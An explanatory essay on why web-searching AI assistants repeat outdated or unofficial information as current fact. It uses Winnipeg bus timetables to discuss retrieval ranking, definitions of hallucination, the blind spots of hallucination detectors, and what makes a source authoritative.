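# Why AI assistants mistake plausible content for authoritative information

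## How an assistant answers a practical question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Most of them can also search the web, and people now ask them questions they used to take to a search engine or an information desk, such as when a bus leaves, when a registration deadline falls or what a permit costs. A practical query is a question like these, which somebody asks in order to act on the answer. An assistant can get one wrong by making something up, or by faithfully copying a page that is out of date, unofficial or about something else. The copied text looks like a correct answer, and often nothing in its wording shows that it is wrong. The assistant therefore needs to know more about a page than its words before it can fairly repeat them as current fact.

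Bus timetables change several times a year, and a rider with a wrong one can miss a bus. In *Riders using AI for trip planning*, an undated thread on the Canadian Urban Transit Association's forum, Winnipeg Transit planner Björn Radstrom wrote that the agency was hearing about high school and university students planning trips with ChatGPT and similar tools instead of Navigo, the agency's own trip planner. One complaint concerned the claim that the BLUE line is the only route to the University of Manitoba, which Radstrom calls completely untrue. When staff tried several AI tools themselves, some recommended routes that no longer exist. Staff also came across a Route 675, which Winnipeg has never had. When a tool did offer a real trip, it was usually a bad option.

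This evidence is weak. Radstrom calls the reports of student use anecdotal, and the follow-up was a poll of acquaintances with children of the right age. The account of the staff's own trials includes no counts or prompts and doesn't make clear whether the tools were searching the web. Radstrom also suspects that AI advice explains the crowding on the BLUE line, but offers no ridership data.

Still, the errors are easy to believe. The City of Winnipeg's *Riding transit* notes that the whole network changed in 2025, which made years of text about the old routes outdated at once. Real routes also have numbers similar to 675. Routes 649, 678 and 694 appear in the City's *Late night Transit service in 10 On-Request Zones begins December 14* (2025), and Route 676 in its *Winnipeg Transit’s spring schedule change includes extended late-night service for 10 routes* (2026). A model that has learned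 this pattern could easily produce a number that fits it.

Another forum member suggested keeping the website current and deleting old pages. Radstrom answered that the agency already does so, but that the outgoing and incoming schedules are both online for two weeks every season.

### From the question to the search

Suppose that on Thursday, 1 October 2026, a student in Winnipeg asks an assistant, "When does the first 676 leave St. Vital Centre for Bridgwater Centre tomorrow?" The student has to be at work by half past seven but does not mention this.

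A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that fetches documents, usually by web search, and writes its answer from them. It does not do this for every question. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a system in which Claude determines from the prompt whether to search. Claude searches for things like current prices, recent news and facts about organisations that might have changed, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge such as mathematics. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini likewise determines whether a search could improve the answer. The student's question should trigger a search under either description.

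If it does not, the answer comes from stored knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. Stored knowledge is a poor place to keep a timetable. It stops at the date when the training text ends, and it has no page behind it that anyone could check. A model whose training text mostly predates the 2025 network would probably know the old routes better than the new ones. The dead routes in Winnipeg may have come from there, or from old pages still on the web. Radstrom's account does not settle which, and the two need different repairs. (Failing to search when a search is needed is a fault of its own.)

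If the assistant does search, it has to write a query, which is rarely the user's own sentence. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after seeing the first results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer research, and the query becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". ChatGPT added the year itself, which helps if the year is right.

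The assistant might turn the student's question into the query "Winnipeg Transit route 676 schedule". This is sensible, but it leaves out "first", "tomorrow" and the direction of travel. It also leaves out the shift at half past seven, which the student never mentioned. The assistant added "Winnipeg", which it may have inferred from the student's internet connection. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may estimate a general location from the IP address, and that a VPN can make the estimate wrong. ChatGPT may also use saved memories, so that a vegan who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. Anthropic leaves location to the developer, who can supply an approximate city, region, country and time zone. The time zone matters because it determines which day "tomorrow" is.

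The search provider cannot fill in what the query left out. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, the data sent to Bing contains no account, device or session identifiers, though it may include an approximate location. This helps protect privacy, and it means Bing receives little more than a request about Route 676 from somebody around Winnipeg. The model keeps the student's original sentence and can return to it when writing the answer, but by then the shortened query has largely determined which pages the model has to work with.

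### Why an old timetable scores like the current one

The search system now has to find candidate pages and put them in order. The older way of doing this compares words: a page ranks higher if it contains the words of the query, especially the rare ones. The newer way compares embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The usual score for a query $q$ and a document $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their arrows,

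$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|},$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

The two lines below, one from an old timetable and one from the current one, give a simplified example of this effect. The departure times are made up, but the dates are the real starting dates of Winnipeg's spring and fall schedules. The fall date comes from the City of Winnipeg's *Fall Transit schedule coming September 6 with improved service* (2026).

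- Route 676, St. Vital Centre to Bridgwater Centre, weekdays, first bus 6:42, effective April 12, 2026
- Route 676, St. Vital Centre to Bridgwater Centre, weekdays, first bus 6:57, effective September 6, 2026

The simplest arrow for a text is a count of how often each word occurs. The old and current timetable lines share thirteen of their sixteen words. Every word in the query "first 676 bus St. Vital Centre to Bridgwater Centre" occurs in both lines, and the query's cosine with each line is 0.78. Adding "2026" to the query raises both scores to 0.82. Adding "October" doesn't help separate them either, because a timetable can apply in October without containing the word.

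Real embeddings would not produce an exact tie, because they reflect meaning as well as wording. But the gap would be small, and there is no particular reason for it to favour the line that is in force. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 1,000 questions about finance, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A good embedding should place the question closer to the first. Across 13 widely used embedding models, this happened 54% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. The models were at chance on four-digit whole numbers, but the best one reached 74% on figures such as 0.8. The paper left out comparisons of dates as too complex, so the 54% does not estimate how often a search confuses two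 timetables. It does suggest that a small difference in digits, such as that between 6:42 and 6:57, can have almost no effect on the score.

Standard retrieval systems are not designed to handle dates well either. *TEMPS* (2026) attributes this to the encoders, the models that turn text into embeddings, because their developers did not train them to distinguish between times. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) describes "standard" retrievers as ranking mainly by semantic relevance, and treats retrievers that use timestamps as a separate class. In *TimelyRAG*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an especially hard case, documents such as regulations, where each amendment changes a few clauses and leaves the rest alone. Systems that rank by similarity struggle to tell such versions apart. When Nam and colleagues added a second score, based on how far the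 date in question is from the period when a clause is in force, a common measure of ranking quality rose by up to 28.6%. Their test documents were synthetic Korean rules and policies, but a seasonal timetable has much the same structure, with most of the text carried over and a few numbers changed.

ChatGPT and Google appear to rank web pages on more than embedding similarity. Google tells website owners that its AI features use the core ranking systems of ordinary Google Search to try to retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages. These features also send out several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information. Both companies may well give weight to who published a page and when, but outsiders cannot see how much.

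Ranking existing pages may also miss an answer entirely. The city tells riders to start with Navigo, which gives them five options after they enter a starting point, a destination and a time. Navigo generates those options when someone fills in the form, so an assistant that only searches existing pages will find pages about the 676, but quite possibly none with tomorrow's trip.

### What reaches the model

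The model that writes the answer receives only what the search system returns, which can be much less than a person would see on the page. In Anthropic's tool, each result has a web address, a title, the content and a "page_age" field, which records when the site was last updated. The documentation lists no field for the publisher or for the dates between which the content is valid. The model therefore has to infer the publisher from the address or the text, which is easy for winnipeg.ca but harder for an enthusiast's site with "winnipeg" and "bus" in its name. The update date is also a weak guide to whether the content is current, because someone may have corrected a typo last week on a page that still shows the spring timetable.

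The retrieved content may be incomplete. The Winnipeg Transit website had a notice among the navigation links at the top that read "There is an upcoming schedule change on Sep 6, 2026". The notice appeared even on *Setting up Trip Notifications*, an unrelated page. Software that extracts the main text of a web page commonly discards headers and menus, and could easily discard this notice with them. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude also writes a small program to filter the results before it reads them, to save space. A filter that kept only the lines containing "676" would keep the departure times but remove the starting date at the top of the table.

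The model then writes its answer from the surviving extracts. It may run into a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and the model's stored knowledge. One extract may list the first bus to Bridgwater at 6:42 and another at 6:57, while the model's training may suggest a third answer. Two of these may be accurate for different seasons. The extracts don't indicate which one to use, and if they no longer include the timetables' starting dates, the model may have little to go on except which text looks more like an answer. In a way, it is worse when only the spring timetable is retrieved, because then there is no visible disagreement to prompt a second look.

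The citations come last. In Anthropic's tool, a citation consists of the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. That is enough for a row of a timetable, but the starting date may be many rows further up the page. Google's guide shows Gemini attaching an address and a title to each stretch of the answer, and in its worked example the titles are only domain names, "aljazeera.com" and "uefa.com". A reader can learn from such a link where a sentence came from, but not whether it was still true that morning. OpenAI leaves that check to the user. It warns that results can be outdated or incorrect, and advises people to open the source, look at when it was published or updated, and use an authoritative one when accuracy matters, which a student at a bus stop is unlikely to do.

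If the user is not going to check the line "first bus 6:42", the assistant has to. It must judge whether the line comes from the agency that runs the bus or from somebody who copied the agency's table, whether the time still applies on Friday, 2 October, and whether it answers this person's question, since a student who must be at work by half past seven needs to know when the bus arrives.

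## How a stale or unofficial answer differs from a hallucination

If in October an assistant copies "first bus 6:42" from the spring timetable, the answer is wrong, and many people would call it a hallucination because in everyday use the word covers almost anything an AI gets wrong. Researchers use the word more carefully but disagree about which errors it covers, and some of their definitions exclude this one. The definition matters because developers design hallucination detectors to catch a particular kind of error, which may not include copying from an outdated source.

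### What researchers call a hallucination

A common definition of hallucination, given by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They had in mind tasks like summarising and translating, which start from a source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts that text. In their example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the text neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

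The distinction is harder to keep when the model answers from stored knowledge rather than a supplied source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) widens the term to fit this case. A "factuality hallucination" conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them, and a "faithfulness hallucination" departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the rest of the answer. The survey lists outdated stored knowledge among the causes of hallucination. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) goes further, with a separate type called "outdatedness hallucination" for statements that are no longer accurate.

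Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject this wider definition in *HalluLens*. They give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When someone asks it in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it agrees with what the model learned. They call this a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination. Their reason is partly practical. Training a model to decline when it is unsure will reduce invention but won't teach it about the Paris Games, whereas giving it newer documents might.

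*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, treating stale training data and bad retrieval as separate failures. However, the broader use of "hallucination" persists. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field that is still refining its categories.

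Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, explain why the definitions keep diverging. Each one assumes a reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the task, and a conflict policy, which decides which source wins when two disagree. An output hallucinates if it makes at least one claim that is false in that world under that policy. An answer of 6:42 is true if the reference world is the set of retrieved pages and the spring timetable is the only one retrieved, but it is a hallucination if the reference world is the actual bus service on Friday, 2 October. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to state which world and policy they use, but don't say which are right.

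For an assistant that searches the web, I would keep the narrow definition of a hallucination as content that no source given to the model supports, because it separates errors that need different fixes.

### Four kinds of answer

An answer can go wrong in two independent ways. It may lack groundedness, meaning that the documents it draws on or cites don't support it, and it may be false when someone acts on it. The two give four possible combinations, illustrated here with the made-up departure times for Route 676 and one real case from Peru.

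| | True when the person acts on it | False when the person acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved page supports it | "First bus 6:57", copied in October from the fall timetable | "First bus 6:42", copied in October from the spring timetable |
| No retrieved page supports it | "First bus 6:57", with a link to a route map that shows no times | Directions to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist |

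According to Futurism's *Travel Agent*, two tourists were on their way to the canyon when a local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard them and stepped in. He told the BBC that a program like ChatGPT "combines pictures and names to create a fantasy", and that people who follow it can find themselves at 4,000 metres with no oxygen and no phone signal. The parts of the name are plausible because Peru has a peak called Humantay, with a popular lake below it, and a Sacred Valley. Winnipeg's nonexistent Route 675 probably came about in a similar way.

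OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes tourists stranded in remote areas. I treat that detail with some caution because the OECD marks the entry's text as AI-generated, and in Futurism's account the guide reached the two tourists before they were stranded. Neither account establishes whether the tool had searched the web. If it had copied the canyon from a travel blog, the answer would belong one row higher in the table, but the tourists would have been in the same danger.

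The bottom right cell also includes some answers that the model did not invent. Suppose a model recommends, from stored knowledge, a Winnipeg route that the city withdrew in 2025. No retrieved page supports the answer, so it goes in the same cell as the canyon. But the route was real, and Bang and colleagues would not call the answer a hallucination. The two answers share a cell because the table sorts answers by whether they are supported and true, not by what caused them.

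An answer in the top left cell, supported and true, can be right only by luck. Suppose Winnipeg Transit had left the first departure unchanged in September. An assistant that copied the spring timetable or an enthusiast's page would then have given the right time. It would still have had no good reason to rely on either source, and the same habit would produce a wrong answer the next time the first departure changed.

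### True answers whose links do not support them

An answer in the bottom left cell does the student no harm this time, but some researchers still count it as a hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) applies the term to a correct statement if nothing in the training data supports it. The argument against such answers is that the reader cannot tell them from false ones.

Correct answers that their linked sources don't fully support may be common. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested them on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, gives the results for 4,326 searches run in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded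 the system from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but judged support on every claim in the overview. An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening and links to a page that confirms it still counts towards the 56% if it adds an unsupported remark about the building. So the figure does not mean that more than half of the right answers lacked support for the answer itself. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims.

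Oumi compared each overview with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of those pages, or sources that Google did not show. Some "unsupported" claims may therefore have had support that the user couldn't see, so the 56% doesn't show how often Gemini made things up. Even so, a user can't check those claims against the linked passages.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The complaint about wrong answers is fair, but Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. That could explain perhaps a third of the 9% that Oumi marked wrong in February, but it does little to explain a rise of 19 percentage points in incompletely supported answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models score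 within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on the fact-checked version that Google prefers.

Google has a point about what people search for, and that reply does not address it, since the fact-checked version is a subset of about a quarter of the original questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access and selected questions that at least one model had got wrong. The error rate on ordinary searches could be quite different. The Times article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour seems especially unreliable, because it applies the 9% to all Google searches, and some produce no overview.

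Oumi also used AI models as judges. The hand check it describes in most detail covered 25 accurate overviews, in which its support checker made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small and Oumi sells tools for building such checkers, so an independent replication would be useful.

SimpleQA has a bigger limitation for practical queries, which Google did not raise. Fan and colleagues point out that under its rules, "reference answers should not change over time", which excludes bus times, fees and deadlines. An assistant that read only five-year-old pages could do very well on such a test, so the 91% figure is almost no evidence about stale answers.

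Some of the errors in the Times article don't fit the table neatly. Google's overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, and then stated that there was no record of his induction. This is an intrinsic hallucination in the sense of Ji and colleagues, because the overview contradicted the page it linked to. Another overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987, but it opened in 1986. One of that overview's three links was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the page both supported and contradicted the wrong answer.

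Outside the test, the data analyst Stephen Punwasi asked Google late in 2025 when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google's AI overview answered that there were "no credible reports" of the death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. The answer would have been correct earlier that year, before Hogan died. The Star does not report whether the mistake came from an old page or from the model's stored knowledge.

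### The hidden claim of currency

One can argue that a stale answer is not a hallucination, because a hallucination is content that no source supports, whereas a page supports the stale answer. The conclusion follows from these premises, but one can dispute both.

The first premise is a definition, and people who care mainly about consequences have reason to reject it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tools for legal research and counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported it. In one example, LexisNexis's tool presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current. That standard comes from *Casey*, a real 1992 Supreme Court decision that the Court overruled in 2022. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A working link to *Casey*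 would arguably meet that description, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would be using a standard that no longer applies.

I think this is the best reason to prefer a wide definition, since a narrow one can make a product sound safer than it is. But a wide definition also groups different errors together. Magesh and colleagues found that the specialised tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and a developer can't tell from that range alone how much of the problem is invented law and how much is old law. It seems better to keep the narrow definition and make clear that an answer can be free of hallucination and still be badly wrong.

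The second premise, that the spring timetable supports the answer "6:42", needs checking. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test: a source $P$ supports a statement $s$, interpreted at a time $t$, if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". Before applying the test, Rashkin and colleagues fill in whatever the conversation leaves unsaid. The student asked on 1 October about the next day, so "6:42" is short for "On Friday, 2 October 2026, the first 676 leaves St. Vital Centre at 6:42".

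Whether a listener would agree that this is so "according to the spring timetable" depends on what the page contains:

- If the heading reads "April 12 to September 5, 2026", nobody would agree. The answer is unsupported, and it is a hallucination even in the narrow sense.
- If the heading reads only "effective April 12, 2026", many people would agree, because nothing on the page indicates that the timetable has ended.
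- If the search system dropped the heading and kept the row of times, there is no date to go on, and the listener would have to guess.

A little notation makes the gap visible. Let $I$ be the validity interval of the timetable, the span of time during which it holds. The page supports the claim that the first bus leaves at 6:42 on weekdays throughout $I$. The answer claims that it leaves at 6:42 on the day $t$. To get from one to the other, the assistant needs a further premise,

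$$t \in I,$$

which is that the day of travel falls within the validity interval. The assistant adds this premise without mentioning it. It is the hidden claim of currency, and in October it is false of the spring timetable. Rashkin and colleagues attach a time to the statement but none to the source, so their test does not settle what to do with a page that was true when somebody wrote it.

A stale answer assumes, without support from any page, that its source is still current. That assumption alone doesn't make it a hallucination, because the correct answer needs it too. An assistant that copies 6:57 from the fall timetable, headed "effective September 6, 2026", is also assuming that nothing has replaced that timetable since. If every such unsupported assumption were a hallucination, almost every practical answer would contain one, and the word would no longer make a useful distinction.

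The departure time is grounded, but the assistant has to infer that it is still current. For a trip on 2 October, the fall timetable's starting date is decent evidence of that, given that Winnipeg changes its schedules by season. The spring timetable's starting date is poor evidence, as anyone who knows how often the schedules change should notice.

The assistant can also avoid inferring that old information is still current. "The timetable that took effect on April 12 lists the first bus at 6:42" is true in October and will stay true. This answer is less convenient, but it gives the student a reason to look for a newer timetable. A system that labels an old price with the current year instead claims explicitly, without evidence, that the price is current.

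An assistant that gives an unofficial answer makes a similar assumption, that the page is authoritative on the question. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an AI Overview that cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were fact. Shao calls this a hallucination, using a definition that covers any plausible but inaccurate output. In the narrow sense it isn't one, because the page did contain the story. The error was treating a joke as a factual report. Rashkin and colleagues' test would not catch this either, because they deliberately leave source quality to other measures.

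An authoritative page can still be out of date. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had five experts review AI-written answers for an Icelandic information service about the European Union. Some answers drew on the service's archive of articles, which experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. Others drew on a web search. The reviewers flagged archive sources only for being out of date. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that grounding an answer in documents "moves the problem rather than removing it". They also found that a web answer's fluency and fit to the topic did not predict whether its sources were sound.

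### Why hallucination detectors can pass a stale timetable

Suppose the assistant has retrieved only the spring timetable, headed "effective April 12, 2026", and tells the student that the first bus leaves at 6:42. This answer can pass all of the common checks for hallucinations.

A groundedness check compares each claim in the answer with the retrieved text. Here the checker finds 6:42 in the right row and passes the answer, even though the time is wrong. It would have flagged the correct time, 6:57, if the assistant had given it while citing the same page.

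Some checkers run their own searches. Fan and colleagues describe a widely used one, SAFE, that reads only the snippets shown in search results, and they warn that it can accept a false claim when an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it. A snippet with a departure time but no date would be ambiguous in this way. Their own checker fetches the full page, which could include the date. But to save space it keeps only the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, so it could drop a date at the top of a long timetable. A new search might find the fall timetable and expose the error, or it might find the spring timetable again, for the same reasons the assistant did.

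Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Invented details tend to vary from one attempt to the next. If a model with no information picked at random from 20 plausible departure times, the chance that five attempts would all agree is $(1/20)^4$, or 1 in 160,000, so agreement would be strong evidence that the model was not guessing. But if the model is given the spring timetable each time and copies the row correctly in 98% of attempts, the chance that all five answers are 6:42 is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. These answers agree because they all depend on one page, so their agreement is not evidence that the page is current.

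Repeating the search as well as the answer would help somewhat, because different attempts may find different timetables and reveal a disagreement. The Star reports that Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. But a majority vote would still choose the wrong time, 6:42, if eight searches out of ten returned the spring timetable.

The model's confidence is the remaining signal. A developer can look at the probability that the model assigned to the words it produced, or simply ask the model how sure it is. Low confidence can be a useful warning when a model is filling a gap in its knowledge. When it is copying from a table in front of it, there may be no gap to notice. If we assume that the old departure time is wrong whenever the timetable has expired, the chance that the answer is right is roughly

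$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{copied correctly}) \times P(\text{timetable still in force}).$$

The probability a model assigns to its words mostly reflects how likely it is to have copied the source correctly. It might assign a 99% probability to having read a timetable row correctly, but if there is no better than an even chance that the timetable still applies, the answer is only about 50% likely to be right.

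In principle, a well-calibrated model, one that is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, would account for both factors. To do so, it would have to know how often bus schedules change. But as Liu and colleagues argue about calibration in general, admitting uncertainty prevents a false statement without supplying the missing fact. The student would get a warning, which is better than a wrong time, but still wouldn't know when the bus leaves.

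To detect that a 6:42 departure comes from an outdated timetable, a checker has to compare the date of travel with the dates the timetable covers, and find out whether a newer timetable exists. The comparison is easy once someone has recorded the dates. Looking for a newer timetable is harder, because the checker may find several labeled as the latest and then has to know which publisher is authoritative.

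## What makes a source authoritative for a practical fact

Suppose a search for the last Sunday ferry from a small island returns four pages, each with a different time. They are the ferry operator's timetable, a page by a retired captain who worked the route for thirty years, the island's entry in a famous encyclopedia, and a travel blog with more readers than the other three combined. People might call any of these sources authoritative, but they would mean different things by it. The operator sets the sailing times, the captain has expertise, the encyclopedia has a good general reputation, and the blog is popular.

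A source is authoritative in the strict sense if it has the standing to settle a particular question. Only the operator has that standing on this question, because it is the source of record, meaning the body that sets or administers a fact, or the register that body keeps. The captain is a better guide than the operator to whether a north wind will stop the ferry, and the encyclopedia probably is to the age of the island's lighthouse.

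### Knowing about ferries and being in charge of them

Patrick Wilson, a librarian and philosopher, studied how people decide whom to believe about things they cannot check themselves. His book *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983) introduced the term "cognitive authority" to library science. Blechinger (2023), in *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*, quotes Wilson's definition of it as influence on a person's thoughts that the person "would consciously recognize as proper". Cognitive authority differs from expertise because it requires at least one other person who accepts it, whereas the last person on earth could still be an expert. It is also limited to a sphere, so a person who has authority on some subjects may have none on others.

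According to Rieh's *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (2009), Wilson chose the word "cognitive" to distinguish cognitive authority from administrative authority. The world's leading expert on a subject has "no power to command". Rasoamampianina's *Reviewing Encyclopaedia Authority* (2014) describes the same contrast as one between being "an authority" and being "in authority". A historian can be an authority on Crete without having decided anything that happened there. A ferry operator is in authority over its ferries, so its timetable determines when a ferry is scheduled to sail, even if a retired captain knows far more about boats.

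Practical questions therefore often depend on the kind of authority that Wilson set aside. His account still helps with an earlier step, deciding whether a page comes from the operator and reflects what the operator has decided. Readers can seldom test this directly. Rieh lists the indirect tests that Wilson described for a text: who wrote it, who published it, what type of text it is, and whether its contents seem plausible. She adds that an established reputation is not enough to give an old text authority now. Plausibility is the only test that is always available, because it requires only the text itself.

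### When the issuer's word makes the fact

In *Status functions and institutional facts*, the philosopher John Searle (2015) distinguishes brute facts, which do not depend on human institutions, from institutional facts, which do. It is a brute fact that a twenty-dollar bill is a piece of paper, but it is money only because people collectively accept it as money. Some rules, such as driving on the right, regulate things that people do anyway. Others have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and applying one of these "creates a new fact". Someone who promises an article to an editor creates an obligation that outlasts the conversation.

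Deadlines, fees and scheduled departures seem to fit Searle's account well, though he was not writing about timetables. If a registrar with the power to set a deadline announces 30 November, the announcement makes that date the deadline, rather than reporting a date the registrar discovered.

*Authoritative Knowledge* (2020) argues that people who exercise practical authority know what they have decided non-inferentially, without having to work it out from evidence as everyone else does. The paper opens with the drawing in *The Little Prince* that could be a hat, a slug or a falling tent. Readers learn from the person who drew it that it is a boa constrictor eating an elephant.

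This suggests an argument for why other pages cannot outvote the issuer:

1. Some body has the power to set the fact by deciding it.
2. Once it has decided, the fact is whatever it decided, until it or somebody with power over it decides otherwise.
3. Any other page can therefore be right only by matching that decision.

In symbols, let $F$ be a claim about the scheduled sailing, $D$ the operator's decision, and $W$ everything that other pages contain about it. Then

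$$P(F \mid D, W) = P(F \mid D),$$

so the other pages add nothing for someone who already knows the decision. If the operator has set the last sailing at 17:45 and forty blogs list 18:30, a visitor who goes with the majority will miss the ferry. Brute facts are different. If forty surveyors independently measured the island's highest hill and all disagreed with the official height, the official height would probably be wrong.

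An assistant sees only a web page that somebody wrote to record $D$, not $D$ itself. Other pages can be evidence about whether that record is right, but how much they count depends on where their writers got the information. Forty blogs that copied one old timetable are little better evidence than one. A report from a passenger who caught the 18:30 last Sunday is better evidence that the operator's page is out of date than all forty blogs.

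There is also a practical reason to start with the issuer. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT and Google answer American voters, points out that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. States United concludes that changes appear on that office's site first, and that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for getting them right. The claim about legal responsibility seems solid, but the claim that changes appear there first is an inference from how election offices work. The study did not measure how quickly they update their sites.

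### Where the official page and the fact come apart

Suppose a city council raises the price of a parking permit from $40 to $45, and nobody updates the permit page. The price is $45, because the council's vote sets it and the page only records it. Smith and Searle (2003) debated this kind of distinction in *The Construction of Social Reality*, where the philosopher Barry Smith accused Searle of confusing records with the things they record. Smith wrote that a blip on a bank's computer represents money, and that deeds record who owns a house. He also gave the example of the Berlin Wall, which people treated as the border in almost every context, although the legal border was some metres away.

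Searle answered that anyone who calls the other line the "real" border is appealing to criteria that should override everyday practice. The two philosophers disagree about how to analyse institutions, but neither position makes a neglected web page the final authority on a fee.

Sometimes, however, the posted figure is the one that counts. Searle describes a Paris café that has to post its prices, where customers owe only the listed price even if they haven't seen the list. Under that rule, if the owner decides to charge more for beer but forgets to change the list, customers still owe the old price. So to interpret an outdated official price, a reader has to know whether the law treats posting a price as setting it or only as announcing it, and the price list is unlikely to include that information.

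A bus timetable and a live feed can disagree without either being wrong. The timetable gives the scheduled departure, which the transit agency sets, while the feed estimates when the bus will actually leave. The agency can schedule the first 676 for 6:57, but it can't make the bus leave then if it is stuck in snow. The timetable is the better source for a trip tomorrow, and the feed is better for a bus due in five minutes. A passenger who wants to complain that the bus was late needs both. The feed's estimate is a measurement, so a faulty tracker can make it wrong. But if the agency uses the feed to cancel a trip, the cancellation is the agency's decision and overrides the timetable for that trip.

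When an agency's summary conflicts with the law it summarises, the law prevails in principle, because the legislature has power over the agency. But that doesn't mean an assistant should always prefer the text of the law. A statute may let the agency choose a deadline, which the agency then sets in a notice. A later amendment or an exception in another section may also change the answer, and a search that returns only one section won't show it. The summary is also good evidence of what the clerk at the counter will do. A reasonable default is to use the summary and, if the law appears to conflict with it, to tell the person about both. Someone who can meet the earlier of two deadlines may not need to resolve the conflict.

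A local newspaper may report a change before the agency's site does, and then it gives the better answer even though it doesn't set the rules itself. Suppose a reporter attends the council meeting and publishes the new permit price that night, while the city takes a week to update its page. The council is still the authority on the price, and the newspaper is right because it reported the council's latest decision, which counts no matter who reports it.

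An assistant has to read news reports of a rule change carefully, because journalists sometimes cover a proposal before anyone has voted on it, or leave out the date when a change takes effect. An article that gives the result of the vote and a starting date is good evidence against an undated official page, but an article headed "Permit fees could rise" is not.

### What a count of links can measure

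Search engines have to rank billions of pages without knowing who decides each fact, and links are a convenient substitute for that knowledge. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced PageRank, the method that made Google's early search engine famous. It scores a page by the links it receives, and a link from a high-scoring page counts for more.

The paper compares the method to a surfer who clicks on links at random. In the usual version, the surfer follows a link from the current page with probability $d$, typically 0.85, and otherwise jumps to any of the $N$ pages at random. The score of a page $p$ is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run:

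$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}.$$

The sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. Each page in effect divides its score equally among the pages it links to.

In a hypothetical web of five pages, one belongs to the encyclopedia, one to the ferry operator and three to travel blogs. The operator and all three blogs link to the encyclopedia, which links back to the blogs but not to the operator. One blog also links to the operator. The formula gives the encyclopedia 0.44, each blog 0.15 and the operator 0.10. The operator ranks last, although only the operator can schedule a sailing. A link from the encyclopedia would raise the operator's score to 0.18 without changing the operator's control over its ferries.

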